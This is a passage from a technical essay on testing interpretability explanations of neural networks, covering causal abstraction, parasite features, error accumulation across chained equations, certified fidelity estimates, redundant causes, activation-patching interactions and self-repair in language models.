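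They also question the evidence from language models. GPT-2 gets 91.6% of the name completions right, but swapping the MLP direction flipped only 4.2% of answers. They interpret this as a failure to find anything. The drop in preference can exaggerate small effects. If an intervention lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025, the model's preference for that name drops by about 50%, but its answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues defend their measure by noting that several components usually share a signal. A component that consistently removes half the preference matters even if it can't flip the answer alone, because three such components together would flip it.

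Wu and colleagues repeated the search and agreed about where the information is. The direction in the residual stream scored about 70%, and the one in the MLP scored 4%. Within layer 8, the score rose from 11% at the input to 48% in the attention output and 69% at the end of the layer. No single attention head scored above 0%, which suggests that the heads carry the position jointly. Anyone who required high interchange intervention accuracy would not have attributed the variable to this MLP, so the dispute on this task is mostly about how to interpret a weak effect.

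For factual recall, Wu and colleagues object that the search for a direction used only one pair of facts. A direction trained to turn "Paris" into "Rome" only has to match a trivial high-level model that always returns the source's answer. They would train the direction on many facts and test it on others, because a direction that generalised would be evidence for a more interesting model.

They accept that the toy network has more than one correct abstraction and compare it to computing x as x − x + x, which copies the input in two ways. On this view, the tests show that we can't distinguish two models under a given set of interventions, not which structure is real. This position is consistent, but it means we can't infer from a perfect score that the network uses V rather than h3.

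### Parasite features

A high score on new examples would answer most of Wu and colleagues' objections to the evidence. But in *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) obtain such scores for variables that the model has no reason to use. They use linear maps, whereas an earlier theorem showed that almost any explanation can pass when non-linear maps are unrestricted.

They begin with a thought experiment in which a language model correctly matches verbs to singular and plural subjects, and an added neuron records whether the subject is a man or a woman. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so the new model behaves exactly like the old one. Another direction in the same layer controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. An alignment map can use a direction halfway between this one and the neuron's. If we copy the value along that halfway direction from a sentence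 about a woman into one about a man, the difference in gender changes the verb, and the model seems to have a variable that makes verbs plural when the subject is female.

Sutter and colleagues call the result a parasite feature. It combines a discriminative direction, which separates the activations of inputs that have some property from those of inputs that don't, and a steering direction, along which moving the activations changes the output predictably. The two directions must be causally independent when the network runs normally. Unlike the directions that Makelov and colleagues studied, the discriminative direction may matter for other tasks, and the steering direction may be active on ordinary inputs.

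The theorem says when an invertible linear map can join them. It makes three assumptions:

1. A steering direction exists. States above some threshold s along it produce one output, and states below −s produce the other.
2. A discriminative direction exists. Inputs with the property lie above some threshold d along it, and inputs without it lie below −d.
3. The two directions aren't parallel, and gap/spread > (max + s)/(2d). Here gap is the smallest distance from any natural state to a steering threshold, max is the furthest that any natural state lies from 0 along the steering direction, and spread is the largest difference along the discriminative direction between two inputs of the same class.

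The proof uses the fact that swapping one coordinate of a linear map has the form

new state = base + [r · (source − base)] × w

The map reads the difference between the runs along r and writes it along w. In a rotation, r and w are the same direction, but other linear maps allow them to differ. Sutter and colleagues let r be the discriminative direction. If the discriminative and steering directions are perpendicular, w is the discriminative direction plus λ times the steering direction, where λ is any number between the two sides of the inequality in the third assumption.

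Suppose d and s are both 1, gap is 1, max is 2 and spread is 0.2. Then λ can be anything between 1.5 and 5, and we choose 2. A swap between inputs of the same class moves the state by at most 0.4 along the steering direction, too little to cross a threshold. A swap between classes moves it by more than 4, enough to take it from −2 past 1. The output therefore changes exactly when the property changes, even if the network never connects the two.

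Besides the three assumptions, the proof needs the premise that the network agrees with the algorithm on ordinary runs. Replacing a coordinate's value with its value from the same input changes nothing, so if the network's ordinary answer contradicts the algorithm, its answer after the swap does too. Addition can meet this premise, but the imaginary rule about women and plural verbs can't.

A second theorem covers rotations, with stricter conditions. A rotation can't amplify what it reads, so the classes have to be far apart to begin with: d must exceed max + s. Also, the spread within a class along the discriminative direction, plus the spread within a class along the steering direction, must be less than twice the gap. The swap then uses the direction halfway between the two, as in the toy network. (The proof in the paper subtracts one direction from the other, which by its own definitions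 pushes the output the wrong way. Adding them instead repairs it.)

### Gender and verbs, carrying and sums

Sutter and colleagues tested whether trained models meet such conditions, using maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. Each map rotates the activations, applies an invertible linear map to just two of the new coordinates, and swaps the first of those two. They searched in the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues had thought illusions less likely.

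The first task uses a deliberately nonsensical algorithm that predicts "is" after "The man next to the counter" and "are" after "The woman next to the counter". The researchers trained maps for Pythia-1B, a language model that handles grammatical agreement well, on 400 pairs of sentences and tested them on 50 others. In many layers, they found a coordinate through which the subject's gender strongly affected the verb. Plain rotations had a weaker effect. The same was true in Qwen2-1.5B, but in GPT-2 Medium rotations did about as well as the more flexible maps, so restricting the search to rotations doesn't reliably prevent such results.

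The second task matters more because researchers had proposed its variable in good faith. The variable is the carried 1 in two-digit addition, which Mueller and colleagues had failed to isolate with rotations when they benchmarked Llama-3.1-8B. For example, swapping the carry from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81. With the slightly more flexible maps, such swaps were highly accurate on new sums. On the usual reading of interchange intervention accuracy, this result would confirm the benchmark's hypothesis that the model uses the carry.

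Sutter and colleagues then trained maps to use the same difference between sums to change the answer by a number from 1 to 9 instead of 10. Carrying a one has no sensible connection with adding 3 or 7, but for every number they found a map that was at least 96.6% accurate. This is their most persuasive result, because if a map can link the carry to any change we like, finding one that links it to a change of 10 is hardly evidence that the model does the same.

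A similar effect appeared in a test of sentiment. In sentences such as "The breakfast was impressive and rewarding", the adjectives should determine whether Llama labels the sentiment positive. But a map changed the label by using the difference between food and entertainment. On new sentences, this made the intended label about 37 times more probable relative to the other.

The researchers also moved randomly chosen prompts to points all over the plane formed by the map's two adjustable coordinates and recorded how the output changed. In the map for the carried one, the two classes of sums lay apart along one diagonal, but both were in a region where the answer didn't change. The regions where the answer rose or fell by 10 lay along the other diagonal. For comparison, the researchers trained a map on subject-verb agreement, which the model should actually compute. In that map, singular and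 plural sentences already lay in the regions that produce singular and plural verbs.

Finally, they removed the plane found for the carried 1 from Llama's activations. Accuracy on addition was 99.1% before and 98.8% after. Removing random planes at the same layer gave 99.12% on average, with a reported variation of 0.13 points over ten trials. On these figures, removing the found plane lowers accuracy slightly more than removing a random one, but Llama evidently adds almost as well without it.

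Removing the whole plane of h1 and h2 was important because ablating a single direction can create an effect in the same way that a swap does. In the toy network, removing V alone on x = 1 gives (0.5, −0.5, 1), and the output falls to 0. Removing both h1 and h2 leaves h3 = 1 and an output of 1.

Sutter and colleagues warn that a small drop in accuracy doesn't fully establish that the subspace is unused, because language models can compensate for removed components. Finding a parasite feature also doesn't prove that the hypothesised variable is missing, since the model could still encode it non-linearly elsewhere.

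Defining causal independence, which the notion of a parasite feature relies on, is the harder problem. The researchers use the term informally and suggest two conditions, each of which should generally be sufficient. The first is that the directions concern things that are unrelated in the training data, such as a subject's gender and a verb's number, which a competent model should process separately. The second is that the directions don't interact in the model's computation, so moving along the discriminative direction doesn't affect the boundary at which steering changes the output. Neither condition is necessary, since a model could process two related things separately or have a mechanism that offsets an interaction.

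The first condition settles the example of gender and verbs but not that of the carried 1, because a carry does add 10 to the answer. There, the charge of parasitism depends on the geometry, the ablation and the maps for other numbers. Together these are good evidence, but not proof, that the high score came from an artificial connection.

### Would the equation test catch a parasite feature?

The gender rule fails even without an intervention on an activation. For "The woman next to the counter", the rule predicts "are", but a competent model gives "is" a higher probability. The equation test and the full commuting condition both detect this failure because they cover ordinary runs. Sutter and colleagues' training and scoring did not detect it, because a swap between two sentences about women counted as successful if the verb stayed the same.

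For the carried one we need a closer look, and a simplified version is enough. The rest of this analysis is again the reference's own. Suppose two perpendicular coordinates matter:

- a records the carry. It is 1 if the sum has a one to carry and −1 if not, and no later step uses it.
- b steers the answer. It is 0 on every ordinary run, but setting it to −2 lowers the answer by 10 and setting it to 2 raises it by 10.

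The state on 27 + 64 is (1, 0) and the state on 18 + 11 is (−1, 0). The alignment map describes them by two new coordinates:

V = a

W = b − a

An invertible linear map identifies V with the carry, and the first equation, which gives the condition for carrying a one, is true on every input.

The equation for the answer also holds if we keep the map's other coordinates fixed. On 27 + 64, V is 1 and W is −1. If we set V to −1 and keep W at −1, then b, which equals V + W, becomes −2, and the answer falls from 91 to 81, as the equation predicts. In the other direction, b becomes 2 and the answer rises by 10. Swaps between sums of the same class change nothing. The equation test therefore accepts the parasite feature, just as causal abstraction does. Checking each equation separately doesn't help, because holding W fixed makes b change with V, a connection that the network lacks.

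If we may change each direction alone, the equation fails the test. When we change a from 1 to −1 and keep b at 0, the map's value becomes "no carry", so the equation predicts 81, but the network still outputs 91. The equation also fails when we change b alone, because the output changes while V stays the same.

Moving a alone is the fairer of these two trials because it takes the state to (−1, 0), where 18 + 11 puts it, whereas no input in this example sets b to −2. Swapping both coordinates from the source run would produce the same state, so a researcher can carry out the trial without knowing the two directions in advance. Sutter and colleagues' map of the plane in Llama amounts to many such trials. Both classes of sums lie where the answer doesn't change, so moving a sum from one class to the other within the plane should not change its answer. In real subject-verb agreement, by contrast,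 the corresponding move changes the verb.

The comparison between the MLP direction in GPT-2 and the whole MLP works in much the same way. If the network uses a variable at some location, copying a larger part of the natural state there should usually still change the output. If the output changes only when a smaller part is copied, the intervention itself may have created the effect.

This check can also reject a true explanation. A network might contain two opposite contributions that cancel when we swap them together. In the toy network, the account based on h3 failed once we enlarged the swap to include both D and E. To say which directions we may move alone, we have to decide which coordinates the network uses. Makelov and colleagues defend the boundaries between attention heads and MLPs because these parts tend to do different jobs. They concede that the illusion is much harder to describe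 as one if we may mix activations across those boundaries. No such boundary separates directions inside the residual stream, where Sutter and colleagues found the carried one.

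## How exactly an equation must hold, and how that can be checked

Read literally, the equation test rejects an equation that fails under even one admissible intervention in a million. Few trained networks could meet that standard, because a thorough search usually finds inputs on which they go wrong. An average such as interchange intervention accuracy allows rare failures, but it can hide a systematic one. Suppose a three-digit adder stores A + B correctly except when both digits are 9. The equation S1 = A + B then holds on 99% of inputs, and the failures on the other 1% look like noise, even though the network gets 9 + 9 wrong every time.

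*Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024) instead looks for the pairs of prompts on which circuits do worst. In one task, the model completes a Python function's documentation by naming the next argument. For one function, the full model correctly predicts "node". When activations from a prompt about a different function replace those outside the known circuit, the top prediction becomes "file", an argument of the other function. But on a task about years, the top prediction stays the same for one of the ten worst pairs.

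### Three ways to relax "every"

One way to relax the requirement is to keep the equation exact but limit it to a stated domain. "S1 = A + B unless both digits are 9" is true of the faulty adder, just as Woodward's spring law is true up to some weight. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, applied this idea to GPT-2 Small, which they trained to add three numbers from 1 to 10 without error. Using distributed alignment search, they found each number separately in the layers up to the fourth, but only the total in layer 11. In the layers between, the sum of the first two numbers scored higher than the other partial sums, but none was fully accurate. They concluded that a layer may hold different quantities for different inputs.

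Pîslar and colleagues' solution is to assign each input to one of several high-level models. Some inputs go to a model that has no intermediate steps and so can't get any wrong. They measure the strength of an explanation by how many inputs go to a model with steps. The more accuracy they require, the fewer inputs the explanation covers, though combined models cover more than single ones at every level of accuracy. A domain chosen this way needs testing on new inputs, because any equation holds on the inputs where it has already passed.

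A second option is to let Z differ from f(pa) by at most ε under every admissible intervention. This tolerance suits continuous quantities but not categories such as names. It can also let a systematic fault go undetected. With a tolerance of 1, the faulty adder passes if it stores 17 for 9 + 9.

The third option is to require that the equation hold for a stated share of interventions, say 98%, drawn from a stated distribution. This is closest to current practice, but an equation that meets this standard can still fail on interventions chosen to break it. An equation with a limited domain or a tolerance must hold in every case it covers, so a single counterexample can refute it.

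### How errors accumulate

Suppose an explanation is a chain of ten equations that each hold in 98% of cases. If the failures are independent, all ten hold in 0.98^10, or about 82%, of cases. If the equations all fail on the same inputs, the figure is 98%. If no two fail on the same input, it is 80%, the lowest possible figure, because ten equations that each fail in 2% of cases can't fail in more than 20% of cases overall. The final output may be right more often than all ten equations hold, since some errors cancel out or make no difference later.

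This minimum assumes we measured all ten rates on the same cases. The equation test usually measures each rate by setting that equation's parents, and the values we set may differ from those the previous step produces. An equation that holds for 49 of 50 parent values scores 98% if we try them equally often. But if the previous step nearly always produces the one value for which the equation fails, the chain nearly always fails too. Exact equations don't have this problem, which is why the earlier proof could chain them.

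Averaging over inputs can mislead even when every measured error is zero. *Quantifying Consistency and Information Loss for Causal Abstraction Learning* (2023) proves that an abstraction can have zero error for the effects of X on Y and of Y on Z, but a nonzero error for the effect of X on Z. For example, suppose a network copies a binary input X to Y and sets Z to 1 if X and Y differ. In the explanation, Y is also a copy of X, but Z is a fair coin toss. If X is 0 and 1 equally often, setting Y in the network makes Z equal to 1 half the time, which matches the explanation. But if we set X, Y takes the same value, so Z is always 0 in the network and still 1 half the time in the explanation.

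If equations only have to hold within a tolerance, the error that builds up along a chain of them depends on how strongly each equation responds to changes in its parents. If each step adds an error of at most ε and no equation enlarges the error it receives, the total error after ten steps is at most 10ε. If each equation can double the error it receives, the limit is 1,023ε. An equation with a threshold has no such limit, because a tiny error can push a value across the threshold and make the output jump.

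Rischel and Weichwald (2021), in *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models*, look for a measure of error whose total, when a model is simplified in stages, is no more than the sum of the errors at each stage. They show that a common measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, lacks this property. In their example, two air conditioners affect a room's temperature. Removing the influence of one gives an error of 0.22, and then removing the influence of the other gives an error of 0.39. These add up to 0.61, but the error between the original and final models is 1.52. With both machines on their highest setting, the original model predicts a temperature above 1 in 39% of cases, and the final model does so in 0.01%.

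To calculate their own measure, we choose an intervention on the high-level model and draw a matching low-level one from a stated distribution over realisations. We run the low-level model, translate the result, and compare its distribution with the high-level prediction. The distance between the two distributions is the square root of their Jensen–Shannon divergence. To see what this divergence measures, suppose someone tosses a fair coin to decide which distribution to draw a value from. The divergence is the amount of information, in bits, that the value gives about the coin. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. The abstraction error is the largest distance over all interventions, and it satisfies

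error(M → M″) ≤ error(M → M′) + error(M′ → M″)

For the air conditioners, the two errors are 0.20 and 0.22. The total error is 0.37, which is within the limit of 0.42. Rischel and Weichwald prove a similar inequality for mechanisms in a chain.

The inequality is of little use for our ten equations. If the network and the explanation are both deterministic and each value has one realisation, any wrong value has a distance of 1, so a single exception gives the maximum error. If an equation fails for a random 2% of a value's realisations, the distance is about 0.10, and ten such distances add up to the maximum of 1. However, the results extend to other distances with the same basic properties, such as the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. With this distance, each step contributes 0.02, so the chain fails in at most 20% of cases. Because the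 0.02 has to hold for every parent value, it no longer matters which values the previous step produces, as long as it produces their realisations in the stated proportions.

### What random trials can establish

If an equation passes 300 random trials without a failure, we can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 1%. An equation that failed 1% of the time would pass all 300 trials with probability 0.99^300, or just under 5%. The faulty adder has this failure rate if we draw its digits at random, so about one such test in twenty would miss the fault. If we draw only sums that begin with 9 + 9, its failure rate is 100%. We would need about three million trials without a failure to lower the limit to one in a million, and random trials could not establish that the equation holds in every case unless they covered all the cases.

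The calculation also assumes that we fixed the number of trials in advance. In practice, researchers look at results as they come in, stop when they are satisfied, and go after suspected weaknesses. Asiaee designed certified interventional fidelity, published in July 2026, for this way of working. The method estimates

θ = E[Y(X, I)]

where X is an input from a stated distribution, I is an intervention from another stated distribution, and Y is a score between 0 and 1. If Y is 1 when the explanation and the network disagree, θ is the rate of disagreement, and the fidelity is 1 − θ. To apply this to one equation, we would set Y to 1 whenever the map gives Z a value other than f(pa).

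The method gives a confidence interval after every trial, with a 95% chance that all of the intervals contain the true value, so we can stop whenever we like. The simplest version divides the 5% risk of error among all the intervals, giving later ones smaller and smaller shares. After 5,000 trials, its interval extends 0.046 on either side of the estimate, compared with 0.019 for an ordinary single interval of the same kind.

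A second version uses an imaginary gambler for each candidate value of θ. The gambler starts with 1 unit and bets on whether the next score will be above or below the candidate, at odds that are fair if the candidate is right. A gambler can't expect to profit from fair bets, so the chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 5%. The method rules out any candidate whose gambler reaches 20 units, and the remaining candidates form the interval. These intervals are much narrower when the scores vary little.

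Researchers may also use earlier failures to choose later interventions. They keep drawing some interventions from the original distribution, and they give less weight to those they draw more often than they would under that distribution. The weighted average still estimates the original θ, as long as they choose how to draw each intervention before seeing its score.

Asiaee tested the method on a network that recognises handwritten digits. The explanations were smaller versions of the network that either kept 256 of the 512 units in one layer or merged the 512 units into 256. In each trial, every retained unit had a fixed probability of having its value replaced with its value on another image.

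| How the smaller version was made | Fidelity, swap probability 0.5 | Fidelity, swap probability 0.1 | Trials to certify 90% at 0.1, simple version | Same, betting version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping the units that vary most | 0.689 | 0.990 | 1,141 | 64 |
| Merging units | 0.559 | 0.984 | 1,219 | 93 |
| Keeping random units | 0.521 | 0.954 | 3,549 | 249 |

The same explanation scores 69% or 99% depending on how many units we swap.

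In GPT-2 Small, it took 357 trials to certify that restoring 13 attention heads recovers at least 95% of the model's preference for the right name. Restoring just three heads also met this threshold, but certifying that took 840 trials. The 95% betting intervals were also tested in 500 repetitions, in which the interval was checked after every ten trials and the run stopped as soon as it excluded a chosen value. The intervals still contained the true value in 96.6% of repetitions.

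Adaptive sampling, which learns from failures, was valid but didn't save time in these experiments. Showing that a poor explanation's fidelity was below 70% took a median of 88 trials with ordinary random sampling and 118 with adaptive sampling. Certifying a good explanation took medians of 1,217 and 3,800 trials, respectively. Asiaee also stresses that the method only estimates a score and can't show that the explanation captures the right causal structure. A parasite feature with a high score could therefore be certified too.

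*Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to certify that a causal model is right about every intervention in a given class. The method starts with a set of candidate models, repeatedly tries an intervention on which the remaining candidates disagree, and discards those that predict the result wrongly. It stops when no admissible intervention within a cost limit separates the remaining models. If the true model was among the candidates, every remaining model is right about all those interventions, up to a tolerance for continuous variables. On images of three coloured digits, the method took an average of 13.6 interventions per image.

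The condition about the true model matters because, when a network bypassed a unit that every candidate relied on, the certificates could be worthless without any warning. Twenty random interventions refuted 69% of the certificates that covered that unit. Random trials are therefore a useful check on an exhaustive search, as well as a substitute that takes less computation.

### Redundant causes

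Let Y = A or B, and suppose both A and B are on. Switching off either one alone doesn't change Y, so a researcher who tries them one at a time would conclude that neither matters. We have to set both parents of Y at once, as with the trainee assassin and his supervisor, and the equation test requires this.

Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, describes two forms of the problem. In overdetermination, two sufficient causes act at once, like two rocks hitting a bottle. In preemption, one cause suppresses another, as the trainee's shot prevents the supervisor's. Preemption occurs in language models, for example with backup attention heads. Mueller concedes that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, where the effects of several causes usually add up and can therefore be measured separately.

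One remedy in the same paper is to switch components on as well as off. If A and B are both off, switching on either one turns Y on, so we discover that both affect Y. But switching on one at a time can't distinguish "A or B" from "exactly one of A and B", which differ only when both are on.

Sampling the joint settings at random may not be enough. Suppose Y is on exactly when at least one of its ten binary parents is on. The false equation "Y is always on" fails in only one of the 1,024 combinations, the one with all ten parents off, and 300 random draws have about a 75% chance of missing it. A high pass rate is therefore weak evidence here. A researcher who suspects redundancy can refute the equation in one trial by turning all ten parents off.

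Chains of dependence cause a second difficulty. In an example that Mueller takes from the philosopher Ned Hall, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The survival depends on the ducking and the ducking depends on the boulder, but the hiker would also have survived without the boulder. Structural equations handle this correctly:

Duck = Boulder

Survive = Duck or not Boulder

Substituting the first equation into the second makes Survive true whatever the boulder does. The mistake comes from chaining statements of the form "this depends on that" and forgetting that Survive has two parents.

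The distinction matters for tests that measure only the output. In Pythia-70M, earlier researchers had found a feature that helps to continue numbered lists, but their circuit contained nothing leading up to it. Mueller repeated the search with the feature's own activation as the target instead of the model's output. This revealed a sequence of features that detect single numbers, then series of numbers, then increasing series. An equation for the feature could include these parents, which the earlier search had left out because it looked for components with a large effect on the output. Including such parents makes the graph much larger, however, since many local causes matter only for a few inputs.

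### Interactions hidden in activation patching

Activation patching usually measures a component's importance by changing that component alone. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows that the result depends on the starting run. We can run the model on a normal prompt and replace one component's activation with its value on an altered prompt, or run it on the altered prompt and restore the component's normal value. The difference between the two effects is the interaction between the component and the rest of the model.

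For "A or B", both inputs are on in the normal run and off in the altered run. The table also gives the results for "A and B" and for L9H9, an attention head in GPT-2 Small that copies the right name to the output. For the head, the numbers measure the model's preference for the right name.

| Component | Effect of removing it from the normal run | Effect of restoring it in the altered run | Interaction |
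|---|---|---|---|
| A, in "A or B" | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| A, in "A and B" | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| L9H9 | 0.294 | 2.575 | −2.281 |

The researchers used 1,000 pairs of prompts from the name-completion task, in which the altered prompt had three different names, so none was repeated. L9H9 ranked first of 144 heads by the restoring measure but twelfth by the removing measure. Four backup heads ranked between 4th and 12th by restoring but between 15th and 128th by removing. By contrast, nine heads that help detect a repeated name were all in the top 26 by removing but ranked between 19th and 139th by restoring, because the altered prompt has no repeated name for them to detect.

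The two rankings correlated at about 0.51 in GPT-2 Small and 0.15 in GPT-2 Medium. When the altered prompt only swapped the two names, the correlation in GPT-2 Small was 0.92. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the interaction disappears if the later part of the model adds the two contributions, and that it is small when the two prompts produce similar activations.

Groups of heads interact too. Replacing the activations of the 26 heads in the known circuit lowered the preference for the right name by 4.75, and replacing those of the other 118 heads lowered it by 1.44. Replacing all 144 lowered it by only 3.68. So the other heads raise the preference for the right name when the circuit is intact but lower it when the circuit's activations have been replaced.

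These results are consistent with a structural equation that includes the interaction, such as "A or B", in which A has no fixed share of the effect. They do count against reading a list of single-component effects as an equation whose terms add up. They also limit what we can infer from one interaction score. Three of the backup heads had almost the same effect whether or not the heads that copy the name were working, and only a joint intervention on both groups revealed this. The interaction scores alone might suggest that these backups duplicate the name-copying heads, because all three, like L9H9, had negative interactions with the rest of the model.

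### When later components compensate

Other parts of a network sometimes compensate for an intervention. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers ablate one attention layer of a language model, another layer compensates. This happens even in models trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training and might help it cope with missing parts.

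Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied single attention heads on ordinary text, including a million tokens for Pythia-1B. They first measured how much a head directly raised the score of the correct next token. They then replaced the head's output with its output on unrelated text and measured how much the score fell. In their example, a head directly contributes 0.5 but the score falls by only 0.2, so self-repair accounts for the other 0.3.

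Whether this refutes an equation depends on which parents the equation includes. Let H be the head's contribution to the score T, R that of a later component, and C everything else, which stays fixed. The equation T = H + C predicts a fall of 0.5, so the observed fall of 0.2 refutes it. The equation T = H + R + C can still be true. If we remove H and hold R at its old value, the score falls by 0.5, as this equation predicts. If we let R respond, R rises by 0.3, so the score falls by only 0.2. This kind of self-repair therefore shows that the first explanation omitted a parent of T and also needs an equation for R with H as a parent.

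A different kind of self-repair counts against the form of the equation. Before a language model calculates its scores, it divides the final activations by a measure of their overall size, a step called LayerNorm. Removing a head often reduces that size, so the division leaves the other contributions slightly larger. Suppose the correct token has a score of 10, the head contributes 0.5, and the divisor falls by about 2%. The remaining 9.5 becomes 9.69, so the score falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. This happens without any later component changing its output, so the equation needs a division as well as a sum. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this effect may account for 30% of self-repair.

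Even after adding the missing parent, we may not be able to write a simple equation for it. In Rushing and Nanda's data, self-repair varied greatly from token to token, even for the same head, and sometimes more than made up for the head's removal, so the model did better without it. The neurons responsible for part of the self-repair also differed between prompts. An equation such as R = c − 0.6H would fit the example above, but this evidence suggests it would hold at best as an average over many tokens.
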